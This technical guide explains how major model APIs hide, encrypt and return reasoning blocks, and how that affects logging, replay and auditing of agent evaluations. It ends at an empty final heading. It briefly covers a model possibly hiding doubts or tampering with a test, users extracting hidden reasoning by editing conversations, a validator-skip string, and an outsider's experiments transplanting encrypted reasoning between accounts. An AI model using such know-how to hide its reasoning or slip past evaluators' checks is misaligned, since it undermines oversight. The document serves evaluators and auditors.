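# Encrypted and redacted reasoning blocks in model APIs, and how they affect the logging, replay and audit of agent evaluations

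## Hidden reasoning in an agent run, and what replaying an evaluation means

A reasoning model is a large language model that generates working text before it answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to such models through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let a customer's program send requests and receive the model's responses. All three companies withhold the original working text. The customer's program gets either an identifier for reasoning that the provider stores, or encrypted reasoning that only the provider can decrypt. The program must send the identifier or encrypted reasoning back for the model to continue from its earlier work.

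Hiding a model's reasoning makes little difference for a single question, but it matters a good deal to anyone who has tested a model on a long task and later wants to regrade the test, repeat it, continue it from the middle, or change one event and see what follows.

### Reasoning tokens and the agent loop

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are often about as long as a short word. Reasoning tokens make up the working text. In its guide to reasoning models, as of November 2026, OpenAI says that a model uses them to break down a prompt and consider several approaches. Anthropic's *Thinking*, from the same month, adds that the model checks intermediate results and abandons paths that do not hold up. Both companies bill reasoning tokens as output, although the customer never sees them in their original form, and count them towards the limit on response length.

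OpenAI says a model may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Reasoning can make up most of the output even for a trivial request. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a guide from the time of the o3 and o4-mini models (2025), a request for a joke used 148 output tokens, 128 of them for reasoning.

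A reasoning block is the part of an API response that represents this work, whether or not it contains readable text. Some blocks come with a reasoning summary, a shorter, readable version that replaces the original reasoning. Anthropic uses a different model to write the summary, and on its newer models includes it only if the customer asks.

An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a command line or a file editor. The model cannot run the tools itself, so it returns a tool call, which is a structured request that a program on the evaluator's side carries out. In an evaluation, this program is called the harness, and it also keeps the history of the run. After each tool call, the harness adds the result to the history and calls the model again, until the model returns an answer with no tool call.

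Suppose the task is to fix a failing test in a small program that reads dates. A run might go like this, with each row showing one step, that is, one call to the model:

| Step | What the model returns | What the harness sends back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning block 1, then a call to run the tests | One failure: the program reads 03/04/2026 as 3 April, and the test expects 4 March |
| 2 | Reasoning block 2, then a call to open the date parser | The source code, with a comment that dates put the day first |
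| 3 | Reasoning block 3, then an edit that makes the parser put the month first | Confirmation of the edit |
| 4 | Reasoning block 4, then a call to run the tests again | All tests pass |
| 5 | Reasoning block 5, then a final message that the bug is gone | Nothing |

The test passes, but the edit contradicts the comment in the source code, and the test may have been wrong. An evaluator would want to know whether the model considered the comment at step 3 or overlooked it. If the answer is anywhere in the run, it is in reasoning block 3.

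All five steps belong to a single turn, which is everything the model does between two user messages. Anthropic treats a whole loop of tool calls as one assistant turn, and OpenAI counted the second API call, which returns a tool's result, as part of the same turn. The rules for reasoning depend on where the turn ends, and many agent evaluations consist of one very long turn. As of November 2026, Anthropic requires customers to send reasoning blocks back within a turn that uses tools, but only recommends it across turns.

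### Why the reasoning travels with the history

Most model APIs keep no memory between calls. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* (December 2026) calls the interface stateless by default, so the client sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI's *Conversation state* (November 2026) calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", though it also describes ways to have the server keep the history. At step 4 of the example, a stateless harness sends the task, the tool definitions and everything from steps 1 to 3. This resent material is the model's only record of having edited the parser. Whoever keeps the history therefore controls what the model sees of earlier steps, and Anthropic lets customers write earlier assistant messages themselves.

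Hidden reasoning does not fit this arrangement, because a client cannot resend text it never received. The simplest option is to discard the reasoning after each step. *Why we built the Responses API*, by two OpenAI employees (Coffey and Mital, 2025), compares this to a detective who forgets the clues on leaving the room, and says that OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface worked this way. To keep the reasoning from one step to the next without revealing it, the provider must either store it or give it to the client in a form the client cannot read.

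OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API, stores responses by default, so the next request needs only an identifier for the previous response. As of November 2026, OpenAI keeps a response for 30 days unless it belongs to a longer-lived conversation object. Anthropic also has a stored option, in beta. As of December 2026, its message threads expire five minutes after their last request, and Anthropic deletes them within an hour of their last use. This works for an agent that is still running, but an evaluator who returns to the run the following week can't use the thread.

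The other route is encryption. Cryptography Engineering's *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), an independent account by a cryptographer, explains that when the client is responsible for carrying the transcript forward, the provider can send it the hidden state as ciphertext, then verify and decrypt that state when the client returns it with the next call. Google's *Thought signatures* (August 2026) describes the same mechanism. A thought signature is an encrypted representation of the model's reasoning that the client returns unchanged. Under either route, the run's carried state is the earlier reasoning that reaches the model's context at a later step.

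Customers under zero data retention, an arrangement for organisations with strict compliance rules, cannot choose storage because the provider may not keep the content of their requests. According to OpenAI's 2025 guide, the server instead decrypts in memory the reasoning that the customer sends back, uses it to generate the next response, and then discards it. The server sends any new reasoning back encrypted and writes none of the reasoning to disk.

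Zero data retention is a valid and often-cited reason for encrypted reasoning, but it explains only why the data goes to the client, not why the client may not read it. A provider that didn't want to hide the reasoning could send it to the same customer as plain text. Goedecke, a software developer, makes a similar point about OpenAI's change of interface. He thinks the old one was much simpler, but wasn't designed for a provider that keeps secrets from the user. Open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves, support his point. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers who run its open-weight model to keep the raw reasoning through a series of tool calls and drop it after the final answer. The reasoning still has to be passed from step to step, but as ordinary text that a harness can log and anyone can read.

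### The reasons providers give for hiding it

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it gave three reasons for hiding the model's reasoning from users: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring that reasoning. Coffey and Mital quote Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who hoped that staff could read the reasoning for signs of, for instance, an attempt to manipulate the user. He argued that this would work only if the company did not train the model to keep its reasoning within policy, since such training might clean up the text without changing the behaviour behind it. Without that training, the reasoning may contain things that the company does not want users to see. Coffey and Mital also list hallucinations and harmful content as risks, and they mention competition.

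In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison wrote that, as someone who builds on these models, he was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's decision to hide o1's reasoning. He interpreted OpenAI's mention of competitive advantage to mean that it did not want other models to train on its reasoning work.

By late 2026, the official explanations centre on that concern, which they call distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* (December 2026) says that the company encrypts reasoning to prevent unauthorised distillation, which it says is often carried out on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts. It argues that a copied model can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic also mentions privacy. Reasoning can contain private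 information that people looking over a transcript don't notice because it is encrypted, and sharing or leaking the transcript might expose it. As of November 2026, OpenAI also removes reasoning when a customer switches model families or organisations, and lists this among its "safeguards against distillation".

These are the companies' own accounts. They give both commercial and safety reasons for the same policy, and outsiders have little way to tell how much each mattered. For evaluators, the motive matters less than the effect on editing conversations. Anthropic says users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation that came before it, and the API now checks for such edits on its newest models. Anthropic grants that editing also has legitimate uses, but an edit made to study a model has the same form as one made to extract its reasoning, so a rule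 against extraction edits will also catch research edits.

### Four meanings of replay

People who run evaluations use "replay" to mean at least four different operations, which have different requirements for the hidden reasoning.

Re-scoring means grading a stored log again without calling the evaluated model. It happens after step 5, when the run is over, usually because the grader was faulty or there is a new scoring rule. The data it needs depends on what the grader checks. An Anthropic engineering article from January 2026 distinguishes a trial's outcome, the final state of the environment, from its transcript, the complete record of what happened. A grader that checks whether the tests pass needs only the outcome. One that checks whether the edit contradicts the comment needs the tool calls and their results, which are all in plain text. One that decides whether the model noticed the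 comment needs to read block 3, which it can't do if it has only the ciphertext. It can use a summary if the harness requested one during the run. The article counts reasoning as part of the transcript, and an encrypted log does contain it, but in a form the grader can't read.

A re-run repeats the evaluation from step 1. It doesn't need the old reasoning, because the model generates new reasoning, but it won't reproduce the old run. The model may open the test file before the parser this time, and everything after that may differ. Evaluators used to limit this variation by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. As of November 2026, Anthropic's recent models reject any temperature other than the default, and starting with the 21 October 2026 API version, any request that sets a temperature fails on every model. A re-run is therefore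 another sample of the model's behavior. Twenty re-runs would give a fair idea of how often the model overrides the comment, but they would not show why it did so in the original run.

Resuming means continuing a logged run from a middle step with its history restored. Suppose the machine that hosts the test environment crashes after step 3. The harness rebuilds the files, reloads the history and requests step 4 from the model. For this it needs reasoning blocks 1 to 3, complete and in order, but they can stay encrypted, even though a grader can't use them in that form. Some providers enforce this requirement. Google (August 2026), for example, rejects requests to its Gemini 3 models that lack the encrypted reasoning during tool calls. If a request is accepted without the earlier blocks, the model at step 4 has the edit in its context but not the reasoning behind it. The rest of the run may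 turn out the same, but it took place under different conditions, so its score should carry a note if it is reported with the others.

Counterfactual replay means resuming a run with one thing changed, to see what effect that thing had. In the example, an evaluator could delete the comment from the source code that the harness returned at step 2, then let the model continue from step 3. If the model makes the same edit about as often with the comment as without it, over a fair number of continuations, the comment probably had little influence. Blocks 1 and 2 precede the change, so the evaluator can send them back unchanged, and the model generates a new block 3.

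Other changes are harder. Suppose the evaluator wants to change the failure message from step 1 but keep the model's decision at step 2 to open the parser. The model produced block 2 in response to the original message, and the block may well repeat it. Sending the block back gives the model reasoning that contradicts the edited history, and the newest APIs may refuse the request or remove the block. Leaving it out introduces a second change, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the message. The most informative change would be to delete a sentence about the comment from block 3, but no client can open the block. A researcher could make that edit with an open-weight model, where the reasoning is plain text.

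An evaluator with the log of the date-parser run first has to establish what is missing from it. The usage figures may show that the model used 900 tokens on reasoning at step 3, but they don't reveal the content, and a careless harness may not have saved the reasoning block at all. Whether the run can continue also depends on things outside the log: the provider's rules on the day of the attempt and, if the provider stored the reasoning, the age of the run. Checking the reasoning is harder still. Anthropic's API can verify that Claude generated a reasoning block, but only when someone sends the block back. Nobody can tell from the ciphertext filed under step 3 whether it mentions the comment, or even whether it came from step 3.

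## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return reasoning and take it back

In step 2 of the date-parser run, the model reasons about the failing test and calls a tool to open the parser. At step 3 it needs both the source code and its earlier reasoning. Anthropic returns that reasoning in a separate block, OpenAI in a separate item that sometimes holds only an identifier, and Google in a field on the tool call. A harness written for one of these formats can easily lose the reasoning in another.

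### Anthropic's thinking blocks

Anthropic's Messages API returns each response as a list called `content`, made up of blocks of different types. At step 2 the list might look like this, with the ciphertext cut short:

```json
"content": [
  {
    "type": "thinking",
    "thinking": "",
    "signature": "EosnCkYICxIM..."
  },
  {
    "type": "tool_use",
    "id": "toolu_01",
    "name": "read_file",
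    "input": { "path": "date_parser.py" }
  }
]
```

Anthropic returns reasoning in a `thinking` block. The block's `thinking` field can hold readable text, and as of November 2026 its `signature` field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The name "signature" probably dates from an earlier design. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 2025, Anthropic described the `thinking` field as the model's internal reasoning and the signature as a token that verified Claude had generated it. The signature is still used for this.

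The `tool_use` block is the tool call. The harness reads the file and sends a second request, which repeats the first and adds two messages. One is an assistant message with the `content` list exactly as it arrived. The other is a user message with a `tool_result` block, which contains the source code and repeats the ID `toolu_01` to match the result to the call. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* demonstrates the same exchange with a weather tool. Its sample code passes the list from the response into the next request unchanged.

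Harnesses that support several providers may not do this, because they convert every response into their own format. In September 2026 Anthropic warned against any intermediate format that drops unknown block types or empty fields. A block with an empty `thinking` field is still complete, because the reasoning is in the signature. When a response is streamed in small pieces, the signature arrives as a single event just before the block closes, so a harness that collects only the pieces of text will miss it.

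The API checks the reasoning blocks that the harness sends back. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes two errors, both with status code 400 (invalid request). If the harness changed the latest assistant message by editing a summary or dropping one of several blocks, the API returns an error stating that the reasoning blocks "cannot be modified". If the harness truncated, altered or emptied the signature, the API returns an invalid signature error.

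Anthropic requires customers to return reasoning blocks during tool use, but it also suggests removing all of them from the history to rescue a conversation that the API has rejected because earlier messages changed. The API therefore seems to accept a history with no reasoning blocks, at least in the current adaptive mode, where the model decides how much to reason. (In the older manual mode, the final assistant turn must start with a reasoning block.) A harness that loses only some of the blocks will probably crash, and its author will fix it, but one that loses them all may finish every run without giving the model its earlier reasoning, and the score won't show that this happened.

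### What the display setting changes

A setting called `display` controls what the customer can read. These are its values and defaults as of November 2026, according to Anthropic:

| Value | What the `thinking` field contains | Default on |
|---|---|---|
| `summarized` | A reasoning summary | Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models |
| `omitted` | Nothing | Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models |
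| `updates` (beta) | Nothing for reasoning, and a short text for progress updates | No model |

No parameter value returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and the model under test never receives it. If the summary for step 3 reads "The comment says day first, but the test is authoritative", a grader who quotes that sentence is quoting the second model's paraphrase. Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but outsiders can't check this against the original reasoning.

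The summaries also differ between models. On Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines are more detailed than the rest, whereas Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning is summarised from the first token. If a grader finds more explicit deliberation in an older model's log, some of the difference may come from how the reasoning was summarised.

Because the default changed, a harness that leaves `display` unset stops receiving summaries when it moves from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, and no error appears. For most evaluations `summarized` is the better choice, because omitting the summary doesn't lower the cost. It only makes the visible answer start sooner, which hardly matters when nobody is watching the evaluation.

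The `summarized` setting has one drawback on recent models. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5, and the Fable and Mythos models from 5.1 onwards can write a progress update before a tool call, telling the person watching the agent what the model has just found and what it will do next. Each update arrives in its own `thinking` block with its own signature, and under `summarized` it looks exactly like a summary of reasoning. The customer receives only a summary of the update, though the model gets the full version when the harness sends the block back.

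A grader should therefore be careful with a line such as "Confirmed the parser is wrong, editing it now". The model may have written it for an audience, and a model hiding its doubts about the test would presumably leave them out of such a note. Under the `updates` setting, any text that comes back is a progress update, but the reasoning summaries are hidden. No setting returns both with labels. When a response hits its length limit shortly after a tool call, the last block may also contain a stock sentence saying that this part was interrupted. A grader should not attribute that sentence to the model.

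An evaluator who finds the summaries too thin might ask the model to write out its internal reasoning in the answer. On Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the Fable models, this request may end in a refusal, with the category `reasoning_extraction` in the response. A task prompt written for an older model could trigger these refusals by accident, so it is worth searching for the category before counting refusals as failures.

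### Omitted and redacted blocks

The `redacted_thinking` block is Anthropic's format for reasoning that it withholds for safety reasons. In a log, it looks much like an ordinary block whose text the customer did not request:

```json
{ "type": "thinking", "thinking": "", "signature": "EosnCk..." }
{ "type": "redacted_thinking", "data": "EmwKAh..." }
```

An empty `thinking` block and a redacted thinking block both contain encrypted reasoning and no readable text, and the client must send both back unchanged. The `thinking` block is empty because of the display setting, regardless of what the reasoning contains, and the same request with `summarized` would normally have returned a summary. The redacted thinking block has no field for readable text, so changing the display setting doesn't make its reasoning readable.

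According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its safety systems occasionally flagged the model's reasoning, and Anthropic then encrypted some or all of the reasoning block and returned it as a redacted block. When the customer sent the block back, the API decrypted it so the model could continue without losing context. At that time, ciphertext in place of text was a sign that a safety system had flagged the reasoning. Anthropic now encrypts all reasoning, so only the block type shows whether it was flagged.

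An evaluator should record each redacted block. In a test of whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a redacted block at step 3 means a safety system flagged part of the reasoning there. The block doesn't show which part, and the flag may be a mistake, but evaluators can still compare the number of redacted blocks per run between models or prompts.

A response can also contain no reasoning block. In adaptive mode, the model skips reasoning on requests it treats as simple. If the harness switches reasoning on or off mid-turn, the API disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. If a log records only "no readable reasoning" for a step, a reader can't tell whether the model didn't reason or Anthropic hid or flagged its reasoning.

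Redacted blocks are rare, but a common bug in handling them can bias an evaluation. A harness that keeps only blocks whose type is `thinking` drops the redacted ones, and the next request fails. Such a harness may pass every routine test and then crash on the runs where a safety system flagged the reasoning. If the evaluator discards crashed runs, the remaining sample will contain too few of the cases most likely to matter in a safety evaluation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic published a test prompt that produced a redacted block, so that developers could check their handling before a real one appeared.

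### OpenAI's reasoning items

OpenAI's Responses API returns a list called `output`, and its entries are items. In the mode where OpenAI stores nothing, step 2 might look like this:

```json
"output": [
  {
    "type": "reasoning",
    "id": "rs_01",
    "summary": [],
    "encrypted_content": "gAAAAABo..."
  },
  {
    "type": "function_call",
    "id": "fc_01",
    "call_id": "call_01",
    "name": "read_file",
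    "arguments": "{\"path\": \"date_parser.py\"}"
  }
]
```

In OpenAI's API, the reasoning block is called a reasoning item. The harness answers a function call with a `function_call_output` item that has the same `call_id`. How the reasoning gets back to the model depends on whether OpenAI stores the response.

OpenAI stores each response by default, and the harness sends back only the new tool result and the previous response's ID, in a field called `previous_response_id`. In the stored example in OpenAI's 2025 guide, the reasoning item had an ID, an empty summary and no ciphertext. A harness that saves such an item has saved only a reference, which becomes useless once OpenAI deletes the original.

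The other mode applies when the request sets `store` to `false` or the organisation has zero data retention. The reasoning item then includes `encrypted_content`, and the harness has to send back the original input and every output item in the original order, followed by the tool result. In 2025, OpenAI returned `encrypted_content` only if the request listed `reasoning.encrypted_content` in the `include` field. As of November 2026, OpenAI returns it by default in this mode and accepts the old option for compatibility. OpenAI's API reference still listed the option in September 2026, so developers will still see it in examples.

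Under the earlier rule, a harness that turned off storage in 2025 without setting the `include` option would have logged IDs for reasoning that neither it nor the provider kept. Anyone who wants to resume a run from that period should first check the log for `encrypted_content`.

A harness has to return all the items, as well as keep them in order. Developers who moved to o4-mini and GPT-5 reported a 400 error saying that a function call "was provided without its required 'reasoning' item". In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer could fix it only by adding a reasoning item, with its ID and an empty summary, before each call. The error can also appear when no reasoning items have been lost. Another post there, *OpenAI API Error "function_call was provided without its required reasoning item"*, traces it to a harness that mishandled groups of calls made at once.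 GPT-5 often made five to ten together, which o3 had rarely done. These are individual reports about 2025 models, so harness authors should test current ones. OpenAI's newer models can also drop returned reasoning without an error, for example after an edit to the history.

For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that harnesses that return the history themselves also keep a `phase` label on each assistant message, either `commentary` for a remark before a tool call or `final_answer`. If the harness loses the label, the model may treat an earlier remark as a finished answer and stop early, which would look like the model giving up to someone reading the scores.

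Reasoning summaries are also optional at OpenAI. To get them, the customer sets `reasoning.summary`, usually to `auto`, which selects the most detailed summary available for the model. The text arrives in the item's `summary` list. OpenAI may require an organisation to verify its identity before it can receive summaries from the latest models.

OpenAI also filters what goes into a summary. According to its guide to the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI's own products use a summariser model that "reviews and blocks harmful content from being shown". This is sensible for a chat product, but it makes summaries less useful for safety evaluations. An evaluator has good reason to investigate if a summary mentions a plan to tamper with the test, but can conclude less from a summary without one, because the filter might have removed it.

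### Google's thought signatures

Google's Gemini API returns a list of `parts`, and its basic format has no separate block for reasoning. The encrypted reasoning is an extra field on the part that contains the tool call:

```json
"parts": [
  {
    "functionCall": {
      "name": "read_file",
      "args": { "path": "date_parser.py" }
    },
    "thoughtSignature": "..."
  }
]
```

The harness returns this part unchanged, followed by a `functionResponse` part with the source code. In June 2026 Google compared the signature to a "save state" that lets the model resume its reasoning when the tool's result arrives. A harness that copies only the function name and arguments into its log loses the signature, even though the saved tool call looks complete. Google's own libraries handle the field automatically if the developer uses their chat history features or appends the full response. In Google's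 OpenAI-compatible interface, the signature is nested deeper, under `extra_content` in each tool call, and code written for OpenAI's models is unlikely to read that field.

When the model makes several calls at once, such as asking for both the parser and the test file at step 2, only the first `functionCall` part has a signature. The harness must return the signature on that same part and send both calls before the two results. If it sends each result directly after its call, the API returns a 400 error. When the calls come one after another, as in the original run, each has its own signature and the harness must return them all. Google also tells developers not to merge a part that has a signature with another part.

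As of August 2026, Google enforces this strictly on Gemini 3 models, even at the lowest reasoning setting. The current turn is everything after the last user message that has ordinary content, such as text. The first function call in each step of that turn must have its signature. If one is missing, the request fails with a 400 error that names the call and its position. Many agent evaluations have only one user message, at the start, so the check covers their entire run.

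Outside function calls, Google recommends returning signatures but accepts requests without them, warning that performance may fall. A text response may have a signature on its last part, which may contain no text during streaming. Gemini 3 Pro Image, a model for generating and editing images, does not enforce the check at all.

Google also documents a way around the check. A developer who needs to include tool calls that Gemini did not make, for instance when moving a conversation from another company's model, can put the string `skip_thought_signature_validator` in the signature field. Google calls this a last resort that will reduce performance. A successful request therefore does not prove that the model had its earlier reasoning, and anyone auditing a Gemini log should search it for the string.

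Google's newer Interactions API returns reasoning in a separate `thought` step, where a readable summary is again optional. According to Google's *Gemini が考えています* (May 2026), a Japanese edition of its guide to thinking, every `thought` step has a `signature`, even when the model has reasoned very little. The step's `summary` can be empty because the customer did not ask for one or because there was too little reasoning to summarise.

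### What an outsider found in the encrypted data

Anthropic calls its signature opaque and tells customers not to parse it. The cryptographer Matthew Green spent a weekend trying to find out what such fields contain in OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, and published the results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, on 29 May 2026. He did not test Google's API.

He concluded that the core of each reasoning block appears to be authenticated ciphertext, which is encrypted data with a built-in check that exposes any alteration. He based this on the random-looking string getting longer with more reasoning, and on the recognisable error he got when he changed any of it and sent it back. He guessed that OpenAI's version follows Fernet, a published standard for encrypted tokens. Anthropic's version had several parts that were checked against one another, so he could not swap in a part from a different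 block. He found no digital signature in it, although the field is called "signature".

Both companies accepted an old, unmodified block later in the same session, in a different session, and even in a session on a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks across different models, while the Claude models were more restrictive. Green inferred from these results that each company probably used a single key for all its customers, but he could not observe the keys directly.

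Green recognised that a request can succeed without the model using the block. In most of his tests the model gave no sign of having read the transplanted reasoning, but occasionally it did. In one case GPT-5.5 reasoned about a social security number, and when Green moved the encrypted block to a new session on another account, the number appeared in the answer unprompted. When he had told the model to keep the information secret, it mostly did so in the new session too. The tests show that a model can read such a block, but not how often or how strongly the block affects what the model does, and Cryptography Engineering gives no rates.

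To test what length alone reveals, Green also ran 80 trials in which he made the amount of reasoning depend on a piece of hidden information. Block length and response time both gave a usable signal of what that information was. Ordinary evaluations are not set up this way, so length will rarely reveal the content of the reasoning, but it does give a rough measure of the amount. If the ciphertext at step 3 is several times as long as at step 2, the model probably reasoned more about the edit than about the decision to open the file.

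OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the findings, and Green sent his scripts too late to change its response. Anthropic said it saw no security implications in either result, though it might warn developers in its documentation. Green added an update to Cryptography Engineering on 11 August 2026, saying that a group of European researchers had turned the idea into a working attack.

His results on accounts describe the systems in May 2026 and are partly out of date. By November, according to Anthropic's documentation, blocks from four newer models could be used only by the account that produced them and linked accounts, and OpenAI was removing reasoning that came from another organisation. The results still matter for logs made before those changes, because a valid block in such a log could have come from a different run or a different customer.

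### Open-weight models and a comparison of the formats

Developers who run an open-weight model themselves can read its raw reasoning, because no provider controls access to it. OpenAI's gpt-oss is a useful comparison because its guide extends the Responses format that OpenAI's hosted models use. The item still has the type `reasoning`, an ID and a `summary` list, but it also has a `content` list whose `reasoning_text` entries contain the raw reasoning as plain text. For the older Chat Completions format, the guide follows a convention from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and puts the text in a field called `reasoning`. A request in that format can exclude the reasoning, so harness authors should check that setting too.

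In the date-parser run, an evaluator could search the text of step 3 for the comment. The text has no signature, so anyone can edit it, and nothing in the format shows whether someone has. OpenAI says the raw text is meant for analysis and safety research, and advises developers not to show it to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions.

The table gives the rules for a run with tool calls, as of November 2026 for Anthropic and OpenAI and August 2026 for Google.

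| Provider | Field that carries the reasoning | Readable part | Duty to return it | Result of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary block | `signature` in a `thinking` block | Summary in `thinking`, depending on `display` | Required, unchanged | 400 error if only some blocks are missing; if all are, the request apparently succeeds without the reasoning |
| Anthropic, redacted block | `data` in a `redacted_thinking` block | None | Required, unchanged | 400 error if the harness filters it out |
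| OpenAI, stored | None; the item's `id` points to OpenAI's copy | Summary in `summary`, on request | Send `previous_response_id`, or return the items | 400 error in developers' reports on 2025 models |
| OpenAI, not stored | `encrypted_content` in a `reasoning` item | Summary in `summary`, on request | Return every item in order | 400 error in developers' reports on 2025 models |
| Google, Gemini 3 | `thoughtSignature` on the first function call of each step | Optional summary | Required within the current turn, on the same part | 400 error that names the function call |
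| gpt-oss, self-hosted | `content` in a `reasoning` item, or `reasoning` | All of it | Keep it through a series of tool calls | OpenAI's guide specifies no error; tool calling may get worse |

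## Which earlier reasoning the model sees, and how much it changes scores

Even if a harness sends back every reasoning block, unchanged and in order, the model may see none of the older ones, because the provider's server chooses which blocks to place in the model's context. The request succeeds and the evaluator's log contains the same blocks whether or not the server leaves any out, so the log doesn't show which blocks the model saw. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their rules for choosing blocks between model versions.

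### All earlier turns, or only the current one

Within a turn, the rules are simple. At step 4 of the date-parser run, the model normally has reasoning blocks 1 to 3 in its context, because all five steps belong to one turn. The differences begin when a user sends a second message. These are the defaults as of November 2026, according to Anthropic and OpenAI:

| Default | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
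| Reasoning from all earlier turns stays in context | Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | GPT-5.6 models |
| Only reasoning from the current turn stays | Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 | Models released before GPT-5.6 |

On Anthropic's older models, the API removes all previous reasoning blocks when the harness sends a user message that is not a tool result. It doesn't charge for the blocks it removes. On the newer models, the old blocks stay in the context window and count as input tokens. Anthropic says that keeping them doesn't hurt performance, but gives no figures.

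OpenAI lets customers choose which earlier reasoning the model sees through the `reasoning.context` request setting. The value `current_turn` limits the model to reasoning from the active turn, while `all_turns` adds any available compatible reasoning from earlier turns. If the value is `auto` or omitted, the model's default applies. The GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6.1 Sol support `all_turns`. Because the default varies by model, it is safer to set the value explicitly and save the `reasoning.context` field of each response, which shows the mode that applied.

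With `all_turns`, the model can see earlier reasoning only if the request has access to those items, either through OpenAI's stored copies or because the harness sends the complete history. The two values have the same effect on the first request of a conversation, so a test with a single request won't reveal a mistake in this setting.

### One run under both rules

Suppose the date-parser task is spread over two turns. The user pastes in the test failure and asks for the cause. At step 1 the model opens the parser, and at step 2 it writes that the parser puts the day first while the test requires the month first. The user then writes "Make the test pass". At step 3 the model edits the parser, and at step 4 it writes that the bug is gone. Each step produces one reasoning block, numbered to match.

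The system prompt and tool definitions are in context throughout. The rest looks like this:

| Step | Messages and tool results in context | Earlier reasoning if all turns stay | Earlier reasoning if only the current turn stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question | None | None |
| 2 | The same, plus the call to open the parser and the source code | Block 1 | Block 1 |
| 3 | The same, plus the model's answer and the user's second message | Blocks 1 and 2 | None |
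| 4 | The same, plus the call to edit the parser and the confirmation | Blocks 1, 2 and 3 | Block 3 |

The difference matters most at step 3, where the model makes the edit. Suppose the reasoning in block 2 mentions the comment about putting the day first and a suspicion that the test is wrong, but the model's answer leaves both out. If reasoning from all turns stays in context, the model can still read that suspicion when the user asks it to make the test pass. If only the current turn's reasoning stays, the model has the source code and its own short answer, and would have to find the conflict again.

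This can also mislead a grader. A model that keeps only the current turn's reasoning no longer has the suspicion from block 2 in context when it makes the edit. But if the log includes reasoning summaries and the summary of block 2 mentions the suspicion right before the edit, a grader might conclude that the model knowingly overrode the comment.

Switching models can change which earlier reasoning the model sees, even if the harness stays the same. In Anthropic's manual thinking mode, the same code runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only the model name changed, but at step 3 Sonnet 4.5 sees no earlier reasoning, while Sonnet 4.6 sees both earlier blocks. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 differ in the same way if the request doesn't set `reasoning.context`. If the newer model scores higher on a test with several turns, some of the gain may come from seeing its earlier reasoning.

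An evaluation with one user message at the start avoids the problem, but some harnesses start new turns without their authors realizing it. A harness may send "Please continue" when the model stops before submitting an answer, or deliver the environment's output as a user message instead of a tool result. On an older Anthropic model, each of these messages removes all the reasoning so far. If a harness sent every observation as a user message, the model would start each step without any of its earlier reasoning, even if the harness returned every block correctly.

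### Clearing and compaction

Reasoning from a long run can fill the context window, so both companies offer ways to shrink the history on their servers. Anthropic's is a context-editing strategy named `clear_thinking_20251015`. Anthropic says it can override the default, whether that is to keep or drop earlier reasoning, so an evaluator can make an older and a newer Claude model follow the same rule.

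OpenAI offers compaction, which summarises a conversation that has grown too long so that the model can continue from the summary. The model keeps only the early observations that the summary includes. A harness can turn on automatic compaction with the `context_management` setting, request it by adding a `compaction_trigger` item, or call a separate endpoint. Truncation is a cruder alternative that drops the oldest messages, so the model loses its first observations completely.

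In all these cases the harness may still have the full history on disk, so the log may contain more than the model saw. An evaluator should record when each clearing or compaction took place. Otherwise a grader reading step 200 can't tell whether the model disobeyed an instruction from step 3 or no longer had it in context.

### Changing the settings partway through

A harness can also lose the carried state by changing its thinking setting mid-turn. Anthropic's API then silently disables reasoning for that request and strips any reasoning blocks from the current turn that the harness sent back. Suppose a request times out at step 3 of the original run, and the harness retries it with thinking off to save time. When the harness turns thinking on again at step 4, still within the same turn, the run continues and gets a score, but the model produces no new reasoning and sees none of the earlier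 reasoning.

This mistake is harder to make with Anthropic's newest large models. As of November 2026, Opus 5.5 and the Fable and Mythos models reject any request to turn thinking off. Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 5.5 still allow it, though Opus 5 and Haiku 5.5 do so only at high effort or below. Effort is a separate setting for how much work the model puts into a response.

Anthropic recommends checking the response for thinking blocks to find out whether thinking was active. A thinking block confirms that thinking was on, but a missing one is ambiguous because the model may have skipped reasoning. On models that allow it, forcing a particular tool call also produces a response without a thinking block, because the response starts directly with the tool call. A harness that forces a "submit" tool at the last step therefore gets no new reasoning at that step, which may be a poor way to collect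 a final answer.

OpenAI supports changing reasoning effort during a conversation on GPT-6 and later models. The harness can add a `configuration_update` item before the next user message. However, the response's `reasoning.effort` field still shows the setting from the request, not the updated one. A log that saves only this field could list a whole conversation as low effort when most of it ran at high. The harness should also save the update items in their original positions.

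### Small effects in 2025, large ones in 2026

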